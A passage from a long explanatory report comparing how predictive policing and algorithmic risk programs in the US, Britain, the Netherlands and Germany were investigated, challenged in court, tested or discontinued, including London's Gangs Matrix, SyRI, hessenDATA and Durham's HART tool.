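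| Discontinuation | 2021 to 2022 by the sheriff's account, with a binding promise in December 2024 | Non-renewal announced in mid-March 2018 |

Several officials in both places knew about parts of the programs. Landrieu's office knew about Palantir, and Browning knew that his schools were sharing data, but neither had much reason to look for problems in an arrangement they had approved. The reporters had no stake in the programs, and they had time and money to pursue records. They could compare what officials told them with documents and what former police said. In Pasco they also had video and the families' accounts of their experiences.

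Neither investigation could force a program to stay closed. Pasco's residents obtained a promise that a federal judge can enforce, but the public in New Orleans had only a statement from the outgoing mayor's press office, which did not bind the next mayor.

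## What did privacy regulators and courts achieve in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany?

Some of the European bodies that examined comparable systems could order the authorities to change or stop them, unlike the reporters in Pasco and New Orleans. In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator acted against a police list of alleged gang members. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against a Dutch fraud-detection system, and in 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against two police data-analysis laws.

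In all three countries, regulators or courts applied privacy law, which requires a government to justify what it does with people's data. They did not have to determine whether the programs worked, which the inspectors in Los Angeles had been unable to do. Their decisions are therefore poor evidence about the programs' accuracy.

### How London scored alleged gang members

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming victims of it, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Each of London's 32 boroughs kept its own matrix, and the force combined them. An entry recorded a person's full name, date of birth, home address, and whether they were a prolific firearms offender or knife carrier, according to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database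 breaches DPA 1998* (2018).

The Metropolitan Police gave each person on the Gangs Violence Matrix a score for the harm they were thought likely to cause and a traffic-light rating from green for the lowest risk to red for the highest. Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix* lists arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use, among the inputs. Using social media gave officers a lot of discretion, since they had to decide whether a teenager who appeared in a music video with gang members also belonged to the gang.

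Amnesty International reported in May 2018 that 3,806 people had been on the Matrix in October 2017 and that about 40% of them had a harm score of zero. It also found that 78% of the people listed were Black, while according to police figures, 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence were Black.

The 27% figure is an imperfect benchmark because serious youth violence is not the same as gang violence. But the Black share of London's list was nearly three times what the police's own figures on youth violence would suggest, which is hard to explain by differences in definition alone. The gap was also much wider than in Los Angeles, where the racial makeup of LASER's list roughly matched that of violent-crime arrests.

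Councils, housing associations, job centres and schools could also receive names from the list. Doughty Street Chambers' *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* says this sharing put people at risk of school exclusion, eviction, loss of benefits, deportation and having their children taken into care. The chambers' barristers acted for people challenging the list. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often these things happened.

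In January 2017, an employee of Newham Council in east London emailed an unredacted list of 203 people from the Matrix to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later got hold of photographs of the list. Some of the people named became victims of violence that year, but the regulator said it could not establish that the leak was the cause. It fined the council £145,000 in 2019.

### What the regulator ordered

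Amnesty took its concerns to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain and can demand information from public bodies. The ICO opened an investigation in October 2017. In November 2018, it announced that it had found "multiple and serious breaches" and had served the police with an enforcement notice, which legally required them to make changes. The force had six months to comply, according to the ICO's press release, which the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reposted.

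The breaches had more to do with how police ran the list than with the scoring. According to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*, staff did not clearly distinguish victims from perpetrators and shared data excessively with outside organisations. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from the Matrix, so officers continued to monitor them. Privacy International adds that the force lacked basic encryption and agreements on how recipients could use the data.

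The ICO also found that the Matrix had lacked "effective central governance" for several years, according to the local news site OnLondon. The 32 boroughs each applied unclear guidance in their own way, so a person's chance of being listed could depend on where they lived. The inspectors in Los Angeles found the same problem when they compared police areas.

The regulator could have ordered the police to stop processing the data altogether, but chose not to because it accepted that the database had a valid purpose. Its notice told the police to run the list properly and left them to decide whether to keep it. In its response, Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix* called the list "not fit for purpose" and said a forthcoming review by London's mayor should go further.

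The mayor's review, published at the end of 2018, also found shortcomings. Police then removed 374 people from the Matrix and said that using it had "saved lives".

### The lawsuit, the settlement and the end of the list

Awate Suleiman, a musician and writer, had long suspected that he was on the Matrix. He tried to find out in 2019, after the deadline in the ICO's notice had passed. The police finally told him in December 2021, after he had threatened to sue, that he was not on it, according to the news site The Canary.

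In February 2022 Liberty, a human rights organisation, brought a case on behalf of Suleiman and UNJUST UK, a group that challenges discrimination in policing. They argued that the Matrix discriminated against Black people, breached the right to private and family life, and broke data protection law. The police settled just before the hearing, which was due in the week of 14 November 2022.

Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) reports that the Metropolitan Police admitted they had operated the database unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life. They also accepted that Black people were disproportionately represented in it. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, wrote that the police had also admitted discrimination. Liberty had good reason to publicise such an admission but did not describe one, so its narrower account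 is more likely to be right.

The police agreed to redesign the system and to tell people, on request, whether they had been on it, what data it held and who had received that data. They could refuse only for limited reasons, and the Information Commissioner gained a reviewing role, according to SMK's *Best Use of Law*. The duty to answer requests was probably the most useful part of the settlement for people on the list, since Suleiman had needed a lawyer and more than two years to get a one-word answer.

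By then the police had already taken more than 1,100 people off the Matrix. The proportion in the title of Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* implies that about 1,700 people had been on it. The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) still called tools like the Matrix "essential in protecting the public". The force probably had not needed most of the names, since it could drop them at once and still think the tool essential.

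In February 2024, almost 15 months after the case ended, the police announced that they would stop using the Matrix and replace it. Liberty's *HARMS OF GANGS MATRIX SET TO BE REPEATED, GROUPS WARN* (2024) reports that the claimants feared the new tool would discriminate in the same way.

That announcement came five years and three months after the ICO's notice. The simplest explanation for the delay is that nobody with the power to close the Matrix had tried to. The ICO had asked for fixes, the police believed in the list, and removing a few hundred names let them show progress. The notice covered only data protection law, so even full compliance would not have settled whether the list breached human rights or equality law.

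Secrecy added to the delay, because the police did not tell people they were on the Matrix, and those people had the most reason to sue. When a case came close to a hearing, the police conceded within nine months of its start. That speed suggests they had not been confident for some time that they could defend the list in court, but because the case settled, no judge examined the evidence.

### A fraud detector that the Dutch state would not explain

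The Dutch case concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. SyRI was a welfare system rather than a police one, but the case matters for predictive policing because the court had to decide what follows when a government refuses to show how its model works.

A group of public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to approve a SyRI project, typically covering a poor neighbourhood. They could contribute up to 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, property, debts and taxes. A central agency joined the files, replaced names with codes and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged, and analysts at the ministry checked the results. A "risk report" marked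 someone as worth investigating but was not proof of fraud, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

Seven parties, including human rights and privacy organisations, sued the state (ESCR-Net, 2020). Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief that warned of "significant potential threats to human rights", especially for the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

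The Hague District Court delivered its judgment on 5 February 2020. Its *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) bases the decision on Article 8 of the convention, the right to private and family life, which Liberty also relied on in London. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

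The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. They left open whether the law was clear enough. They decided the case on proportionality, which required them to know how deeply SyRI intruded into people's lives.

The claimants said SyRI could mine large amounts of data for patterns and build profiles of people, while the state said it only compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. If someone claims housing benefit for one address while registered at another, an official can explain the discrepancy and the person can dispute it. A statistical pattern linking low income, debts and a postcode to fraud is much harder to dispute.

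The state refused to disclose the model and its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not verify the state's description of the model. They also noted that the law allowed more advanced techniques than the state said it used.

The government ran SyRI in disadvantaged areas, so the model might have linked fraud to poverty or a migrant background. The court also found that nobody could check whether the safeguards against such discrimination were adequate, though it did not find that the model had made these links.

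Under Article 8, once claimants show an interference, the state has to justify it. The court held that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance because it kept so much of the model secret. The court declared the legislation not binding, which removed the legal basis for using the system.

In Los Angeles, by contrast, the police kept PredPol although nobody could establish its effect. If the police had been required to justify using the software, the lack of evidence would have counted against it.

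The state's worry about disclosure had some basis, since a published list of fraud indicators helps a careful fraudster. But it had options between publishing everything and revealing nothing, such as letting an independent body examine the model in confidence. The judgment does not rule out a system with that kind of check. It contains no estimate of how many people SyRI wrongly flagged.

The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that pressure from the lawsuit had led several cities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the court ruled.

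### What Germany's constitutional court struck down

German law on police powers varies by state. Hesse in 2018 and Hamburg in 2019 passed laws letting police link separate databases and search across them. Hesse bought Gotham from Palantir, whose software New Orleans had used, and called its version hessenDATA. Police there used it thousands of times a year. Hamburg's police had not used their new power.

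The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings civil rights test cases, challenged both laws. Anyone in Germany can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, but they usually have to go through the lower courts first. These cases could skip that step, GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Eickstädt and Kurz, 2026), because people under secret surveillance may never find out about it. The court therefore lets people challenge the law itself if they can show that they are more likely than others to be affected. Suleiman had no such option during the two years he spent trying to learn whether he was on London's list.

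Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis on 16 February 2023. The headnotes of the ruling, *Automated data analysis* (2023), state that analysing stored data interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data police process. This is a person's right to decide what happens to information about them, and it protects witnesses and victims in police files as much as suspects.

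According to *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its own judgment, automated analysis of police data is a separate intrusion from the original collection of the data. Suppose police hold a man's address because he reported a burglary, his number plate because he witnessed a crash, and his phone number because it appeared in a suspect's contacts. Each fact reveals little by itself, but software that combines them can suggest a connection to the suspect that no officer had seen and that may be wrong.

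Rather than ban the method, the judges set conditions for its use that become stricter as the analysis becomes more intrusive.

| Type of analysis | What police need in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Large amounts of data and complex methods | An identifiable danger to life, liberty or something of similar weight |
| Less intrusive analysis | An identifiable danger of fairly serious crime, or a lower threshold where life or similar interests are at stake |
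| Analysis that only speeds up what officers could find by hand, or only identifies dangerous places | Respecting the purpose for which police collected the data may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" means, roughly, that facts already point to a particular harm. A general expectation that someone with a certain record will reoffend would not qualify, so Chicago's list would have had great difficulty meeting the standard in the top row. A burglary forecast map like PredPol's would probably fall in the bottom row if it produced no information about individuals.

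The laws in Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limit on the data police could analyse or the methods they could use, so the strictest conditions applied, and neither law met them. Both allowed police to run an analysis as a precaution against serious crimes, without an identifiable danger. The court noted that the wording would even have permitted automated forecasts of how dangerous a person was, which it called "predictive policing".

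Hesse's police told the court that in practice they were more careful, running an analysis only after a crime, or at least the suspicion of one, and only if they expected similar crimes to follow. The judges replied that these conditions still did not amount to an identifiable danger. The technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available, but that did not help the police's case, because the judges had to assess what the law permitted.

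The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because police there already relied on the software. In the meantime, to use it, officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to write down their reasons each time and could not use data from phone taps, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

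The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Both laws also allowed analysis to avert dangers to certain legal interests, but the court found the complaints against that power inadmissible.

### More laws after the ruling

The court had asked for better laws, so the states wrote new ones. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, observes that the judges asked for improvements without rejecting the tool, as they had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of security agencies. A wave of legislation followed in states that had not been party to the case and in the federal parliament. By December 2026, police in four of Germany's 16 states were using Palantir's software.

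The ruling told legislators how to make the analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which databases police can include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of this guidance. New bills would also let two federal police forces use the analysis. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the drafts leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep people in control and let those affected go to court.

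The GFF has gone back to court over several of the laws. Its case list, GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, shows how slowly this works:

| State | Complaint | Position |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | State changed the law in late 2025, and the court declined to hear the case in February 2026 |
| Hesse, new law | June 2024 | Pending |
| Bavaria | July 2025 | Pending |

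Görlitz says the North Rhine-Westphalian complaint lapsed because the state had replaced the provisions it attacked. The court's refusal to hear the case was therefore not an approval of the new law. Police in the state can still use Gotham, and a headline on the netzpolitik.org topic page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* reports the state data protection commissioner's view that the new law is also unconstitutional. The GFF says police in Bavaria used their version of the software for at least a year without a legal basis.

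The most detailed account of what changed in Hesse comes from an expert statement that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, gave the court in March 2026. The club supports the Bavarian complaint, so it is not neutral. The statement, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), cites reporting by German broadcasters that police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, or 60 times per working day. The club infers that hessenDATA has become an everyday tool. That seems reasonable given that the law reserves this power for serious threats, though a single investigation could involve many searches.

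The same reporting found that Hesse had not reduced the amount of data in the system after the ruling. The software still processed all of it but hid some results from the 2,000 officers who used it. If that is correct, the state changed what officers could see but not the processing that the court had identified as the intrusion. In December 2024, Hesse also lifted restrictions on using AI in the system.

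Kurz and colleagues are especially concerned about record-keeping under Hesse's law, which requires the police to log who uses the software but not which data it combined or how. Updates can change the software's methods, so an auditor might be unable to reconstruct why it connected two people a year earlier. The same problem prevented the inspectors in Los Angeles from tracing stops back to LASER, and in Hesse it would be built into the software.

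Bavaria commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute, a research organisation, to examine its version of the software in 2023. The review cost €430,000, but it covered the software at only one point in time and, according to the club, did not estimate how often it produced false hits.

### What each body could force the state to do

| | ICO | The Hague District Court | German Federal Constitutional Court |
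|---|---|---|---|
| What it examined | How police ran the list | The law, and whether the state could justify it | What the law permitted |
| Access to internal documents | Could demand them | State withheld the model and lost | Hardly needed them |
| Power it used | Ordered changes within six months | Declared the law not binding | Voided one law, restricted another |
| What happened next | Police kept the list for five years | State accepted the ruling | States passed new laws |

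Of the regulators and courts in the three countries, the ICO saw the most of how a program worked but did the least to stop it. This was partly its own choice, because it had the power to order more. When a regulator finds that a badly run list has a valid purpose, it will naturally ask the police to run the list better, and it then depends on them to make the changes.

The Hague court's approach suits opaque systems best because it made secrecy a risk for the government instead of a defence, which gave it a reason to disclose how they work. But the approach needs a claimant with the money and standing to sue. The claimants in The Hague also had the help of a published law that described SyRI, so a secret program like New Orleans's would not have come before that court.

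Among the three countries, only Germany's constitutional court stopped a program before anyone used it. Hamburg's police lost the power to run analyses before they had run any, so nobody had been wrongly flagged and there were no results to dispute. But a parliament can respond to such a ruling by passing a new law, which complainants then have to challenge from the start. The court received 4,722 constitutional complaints in 2025 and will decide only a small share of them. Hesse's police have continued to use hessenDATA while the complaint against the state's new law is pending.

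## Which systems were stopped by testing or internal review?

In Britain, several police tools ended after developers, police staff and advisers tried to find out whether they worked, and raised doubts or could not show a benefit. The courts in the Netherlands and Germany could rule against a system without knowing this. The best-documented British case is a model for predicting serious violence, whose developers found a mistake in their code a few months after saying that the model was nearly ready.

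### A thousand times better than chance

The National Data Analytics Solution was a British project to build analysis tools for police across the country. The Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) funded it, West Midlands Police led it, and staff from the consultancy Accenture worked on it. Its "most serious violence" model used police records to predict who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years.

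The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) lists crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and files on organised crime among the data. The developers used these to calculate how often a person had been an offender or a victim, how closely reports about them resembled text about guns or knives, and how near they were to violent offenders in a network of associates. The developers left out race and location.

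In November 2019 the project team took the model to the West Midlands ethics committee, which advises the force and the elected commissioner who oversees it. The committee's members come from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee's influence. The commissioner's office publishes the committee's papers and minutes.

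The team planned to flag 100 to 150 people for each force, about as many as officers could work with. It believed the model's precision, the share of flagged people who would go on to commit such an offence, was 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire.

The minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019) record that the data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 (0.05%) committed a first offence of this kind. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the model, argued that finding a group in which more than half would offend was an unprecedented chance to help people early. Almost every member thought that share, 54%, was very low. They voted unanimously to ask for more information, including evidence that the model would tell officers anything new.

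But 54% was about a thousand times the 0.05% expected from picking names at random. The committee doubted the figure because it seemed too low, but there was arguably more reason to suspect it was too high.

An external reviewer had already checked the method and results. The reviewer recommended rebalancing the training data, trying other algorithms and choosing the variables more carefully, but did not mention a coding error. The developers found the error while preparing the model for use. They reported it in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020), saying only that it was in the definition of the training data, the past cases from which the model learned. They now said that it was not feasible with the available data to identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree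 of precision".

In July the team withdrew the figures of 54 and 74 and told the committee that the real precision was "significantly lower". It had also tried easier targets, the easiest of which counted any serious violence, with or without a weapon and whether or not it was the person's first such offence. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) reports that this version had the best precision of the five the team compared, but still fell short of what the team had believed the original could do. The original model's true precision must therefore have been lower than this version's.

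### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model that predicts something almost nobody does, because a program that flagged no one would have been correct for 99.95% of the 2.4 million people.

Suppose police have records on 10,000 people, five of whom will commit serious violence, which is close to the real rate. A model catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It classifies 99% of the 10,000 people correctly. But 1% of 9,995 is about 100, so the police receive 104 names, and 100 of them are false alarms.

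The same model would look far better if its developers tested it on a sample with too many offenders:

| | Real proportions | Sample with one offender in ten |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Future offenders | 5 | 1,000 |
| Offenders flagged | 4 | 800 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 100 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4% | 90% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the example shows how a mistake about who belongs in the data can make a nearly useless list look excellent. The British developers trained their own model on data in which about 10% of people were offenders, a common technique that does no harm if the final test uses real proportions. They said they had tested the model on later cases it had not seen, and there is no evidence that the mix caused their error.

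Precision also doesn't measure how many people a model misses. Even at the rates first claimed, two lists of 100 names, one for each force, would together have included 128 future offenders, at most about a tenth of the 1,300.

In spring 2020 the committee recommended a plainer way to report results for the project's other model, which was designed to detect modern slavery. The team should say how many people the model would identify in a population of a stated size, how many of those identifications would be wrong, and how many people it would miss. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), which prints the members' comments beside the project's replies, shows that the existing reporting had confused one member, who took a figure of about 60% to be the share of flagged cases that were right. The team had to explain that it measured something else.

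### What the committee did with the finding

The developers responded to the coding error by looking for a different kind of violence to predict. One committee member asked why they had started this work before finding out why the first model had failed. Another called the error a "stark reminder" that police might have imposed sanctions on people they had no reasonable basis to suspect. The committee advised the developers to consider whether police data could support violence prediction at all.

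The team returned in July with a model that predicted any serious violence. About 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in its data committed such an offence, so the event it predicted was much less rare. But many of the people with the highest scores were already well known to the police, who had often tried to intervene. The team therefore proposed using the scores to narrow lists that forces drew up themselves.

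The test of the new model used past data from Project Guardian, a West Midlands effort against knife crime. A reconstruction of Guardian's method picked 65 people, 24 of whom (37%) committed serious violence in the next two years. The new model rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of those 29 (45%) committed serious violence in the same period.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Of the 36 people the model did not rate as elevated risk, 11 also committed serious violence, so police who concentrated on the 29 rated as elevated risk would have overlooked almost half of the offenders on their list. With so few people, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The team called the results preliminary because the numbers were small, and said it would have to run the models several more times to be sure.

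On 1 July 2020 the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. According to the minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), the committee still had too little information on how the model improved on existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, and what would protect young people from harmful interventions. Members had raised these concerns more than once, and one felt the project was "being pushed forward no matter what".

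The committee did not oppose police analytics in general, and at the same meeting it backed the modern slavery model with minor amendments. It also praised the force's data scientists for abandoning a project to predict violence from reports of community tension. They had found that the reports stayed fairly stable while violence rose, and told the committee they could not build a useful model.

The committee could only advise the force and the commissioner, who make their own decisions. But Dale had said that the violence model would not go ahead unless the committee had considered it, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) lists it as paused. The developers found the error themselves, and the committee kept asking what the model was for, which made it harder to repair the code and carry on.

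In 2023 the force's data scientists brought the committee another project on serious violence and acknowledged that police data might be insufficient for a valid model. The committee recommended that they look more closely at existing research on what precedes such violence before attempting one (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023).

### Durham chose which mistakes to make

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, got much further. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, built it with Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge to advise custody officers, who decide what happens to people after arrest. HART rated people high risk if it predicted they would commit a serious offence in the next two years, moderate risk if it predicted only a less serious one, and low risk if it predicted none. People rated moderate, but not those rated high, could join Checkpoint,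 a rehabilitation program that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

HART was a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions about their history. Its developers used 34 predictors, mostly about past offending, from about 104,000 custody records. The method lets designers give some kinds of mistakes more weight than others, and the force chose the weights.

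Durham Police considered the worst mistake to be a low rating for someone who then committed a serious offence. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, put the rate of that error at 2% in a test on 14,882 custody records from 2013. HART kept the rate low by giving more people higher ratings. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time, which seems to be a misreading, because a low rating was also wrong if the person committed a minor offence.

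The tilt shifted the harm of mistakes from possible victims to suspects. A person wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance to avoid prosecution. Some preference is unavoidable, because moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other. But how many suspects should lose that chance to prevent one serious offence is a moral question that cannot be answered by testing on old records.

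Even with the tilt, HART gave a high rating to only 52.7% of the people in the 2013 data who went on to commit serious offences, down from 72.6% in the data used to build it. Its overall accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.8%, according to Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. They call the validation independent, but this is truer of the data than of the evaluator, Sheena Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice and whose thesis supervisor was Barnes. Oswald, Grace and colleagues still deserve credit for publishing a clear drop in accuracy.

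Durham also compared HART's forecasts with those of its officers, a check that most forces never made. Officers had to record their own forecast whenever they used HART. Early results showed that they agreed with it 55.5% of the time and preferred the middle category. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that the two-year pilot found HART only slightly better overall than the officers at predicting reoffending.

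The campaign group Fair Trials gives HART's accuracy in that later research as 53.8% and compares it to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair to HART, because random guessing among three categories would be right only about a third of the time. The officers are a better benchmark, and HART was only slightly more accurate than they were, despite having 4.2 million decision points.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that the tool was used on 12,200 people in 22,265 assessments between 2016 and 2021, and that about 15% of the assessments were high risk. The figures for the three risk categories add up to 400 more than the total number of assessments, so at least one figure is wrong. Durham police have not said how many people they prosecuted after a high rating, and officers could overrule the tool, so nobody outside the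 force can tell how many cases the tool changed.

HART drew particular criticism for using postcode profiles that Durham bought from Experian, a credit and marketing data company. The profiles had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", a label for supposedly multicultural families in overcrowded flats. HART's own researchers warned in 2017 that postcode data could create the same kind of feedback loop as crime maps, with extra arrests in an area raising its residents' scores. By then the force was removing some of the postcode data, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*.

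Durham stopped using HART in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal standards. That explanation is plausible, since a model trained on arrests from 2008 to 2012 goes out of date and the force would have had to rebuild and retest it regularly. It also suggests that oversight ended HART by making it expensive to run properly, without anyone having to rule it unfair. HART's small advantage over officers probably also weakened the case for paying for it.

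Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because officers' unaided judgment is also biased and much harder to check. They cite a review of 31 studies in which such tools generally predicted better than unstructured human judgment. HART's pilot partly supports their argument. But they note that forces often have few or no staff who can retrain a model or tell when it has stopped working, and Durham gave a similar reason for stopping HART.

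### Kent's contract and Bristol's scores for children

Kent Police, the first British force to try PredPol, cancelled its contract because it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime, according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. That difficulty does not prove that the software failed. In their own field trials in Los Angeles, the developers had struggled to separate its effect from that of ordinary patrols, so a single force had little chance of doing so.

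Avon and Somerset Police built two models for a database that it ran with Bristol's city council. The models scored children on their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, using police files and council and school data such as absences and free school meals. The staff who received the scores were the first to notice a problem. Gary Davies, who led the council's team, recalled that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers.

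The police then also wanted to score children in four neighbouring council areas. They could not reach an agreement with those councils on sharing data, so they rebuilt the models using only police data. Staff soon noticed that some people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored lower than burglars, and that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One worker who had been checking 30 names at a time gradually gave up.

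The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. The non-profit Social Finance finished an outside review at about the same time and called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project. The reviewers had wanted to test the models, but nobody could find the source code. Neither the council nor the police appear to have kept a record of why the models were dropped.

Social workers could spot these errors because they knew the children. The model was built mainly to find vulnerable children whom social workers had not identified, but they had no way to notice when it missed one. Without the code, nobody can now work out how many of these children it missed.

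### What the tests could not measure

Everyone who found these weaknesses could compare scores with real cases. The national project's developers had the training data, Durham had custody records and its officers' forecasts, and Bristol's staff had their caseloads. The West Midlands ethics committee read summaries, which could not have revealed a coding error, but its published minutes let the public follow what happened there. In Bristol, reporters had to reconstruct events years later through public records requests.

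Avon and Somerset Police also had an ethics committee. In 2016 it advised that the public must be told about predictive analytics, but it does not seem to have discussed the subject after 2017. The force says a separate group reviews each data project, but that group has never met because the force decided that none of its models raised a potential ethical issue. In the West Midlands, by contrast, the project team had to bring the violence model back to the committee whether or not the team saw a problem.

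The developers of the violence model found their error before any officer had acted on a score, whereas Durham tested its tool when it was in use or about to be, so the tool's mistakes could already affect someone's prosecution.

Even a careful accuracy test would have missed some harms. Durham checked HART against later arrests, so the test had the same gaps and distortions as the records behind the model. If HART rated people from a heavily policed neighbourhood as riskier, the extra arrests there would make that rating look correct.

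In 2019 the West Midlands committee also raised the problem that a prediction is itself new police data about a person, and can affect them and their family whether or not it comes true. Members asked what would happen to someone who refused the help that police offered. The project team had no clear answer, and more precise scores would not have given them one.

Accuracy tests also do not help people who cannot find out what information police hold about them. Awate Suleiman could not find this out in London. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked Avon and Somerset Police in early 2024 how they were using his data. They refused to say, but months later, after he had hired lawyers, they confirmed that he was in an app designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. In 2025 they told him that he had a profile but no risk score, because they had not linked him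 to an offence in the past two years. He still does not know what else the profile contains.

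## What replaced the discontinued programs, and what rules apply now?

Police usually continued predictive policing after dropping a program. Forces in Los Angeles and London replaced theirs, and a larger company offered Geolitica's customers its own product. British and American agencies have also started new projects, some of which use more intimate data than the old ones did.

### The successors

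In 2020, the Los Angeles police adopted a strategy called data-informed, community-focused policing. The department promised more consultation with residents but still used crime data to help decide where officers should concentrate. Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, judged that the strategy shared many of the flaws of earlier programs. It may also be harder to audit. LASER had a written formula, so inspectors could compare what stations did with what the checklist required. Inspectors have much less to compare if commanders choose areas by discussing crime maps with their staff.

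London's Metropolitan Police replaced the Gangs Violence Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the violence that police records link them to. Officers no longer have to decide whether someone belongs to a gang, which was one of the vaguest parts of the old system. But police records include suspicions and intelligence as well as convictions, so the new list could have much of the same racial imbalance as the old one. Regular figures on who is listed would be needed to tell whether it does.

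New South Wales, Australia, began a person-based program called the Suspect Target Management Plan in 2000. Police picked people they thought likely to offend, including children, then stopped them often and visited their homes, much as deputies did in Pasco. The state's Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, an independent body that investigates police misconduct, spent years reviewing the plan's use on young people and published a highly critical final report in October 2023. The police stopped using the plan on children and said they would phase it out for adults. Officers kept their ordinary powers to stop people and knock on doors, so ending the plan protects young people only if officers also change whom they visit and why.

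Geolitica's former customers can buy SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, which also forecasts where crime will happen and suggests patrols. It was developed from HunchLab, which used machine learning instead of Geolitica's earthquake formula. Ratcliffe's team tested HunchLab independently in Philadelphia, with mixed results. Better forecasts would be of little use to a department that hardly looked at Geolitica's maps.

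### Old scores and the people on the lists

Closing a program does not erase its records. Chicago's scores also appeared in arrest reports, so switching off the dashboard could not have removed every copy. Neither the Chicago nor the Los Angeles police appear to have announced deleting the old scores, or to have notified everyone on their lists.

London went furthest in letting people find out whether they had been listed. Because of the 2022 settlement, people there can ask whether they were on the Matrix and who received their data, but they have to think to ask. In Los Angeles, the inspectors recommended telling people they were listed and letting them appeal. The police scrapped LASER about a month later, so they never had to build that process. Ending the program helped people who might have been listed later, but those whose photographs had already gone out in a bulletin still did not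 find out.

In 2021, while its program was still running, the Pasco sheriff's office sent some people letters telling them that it had selected them as prolific offenders. Such a letter is of limited use unless the recipient can dispute the label.

### Programs in use in 2025 and 2026

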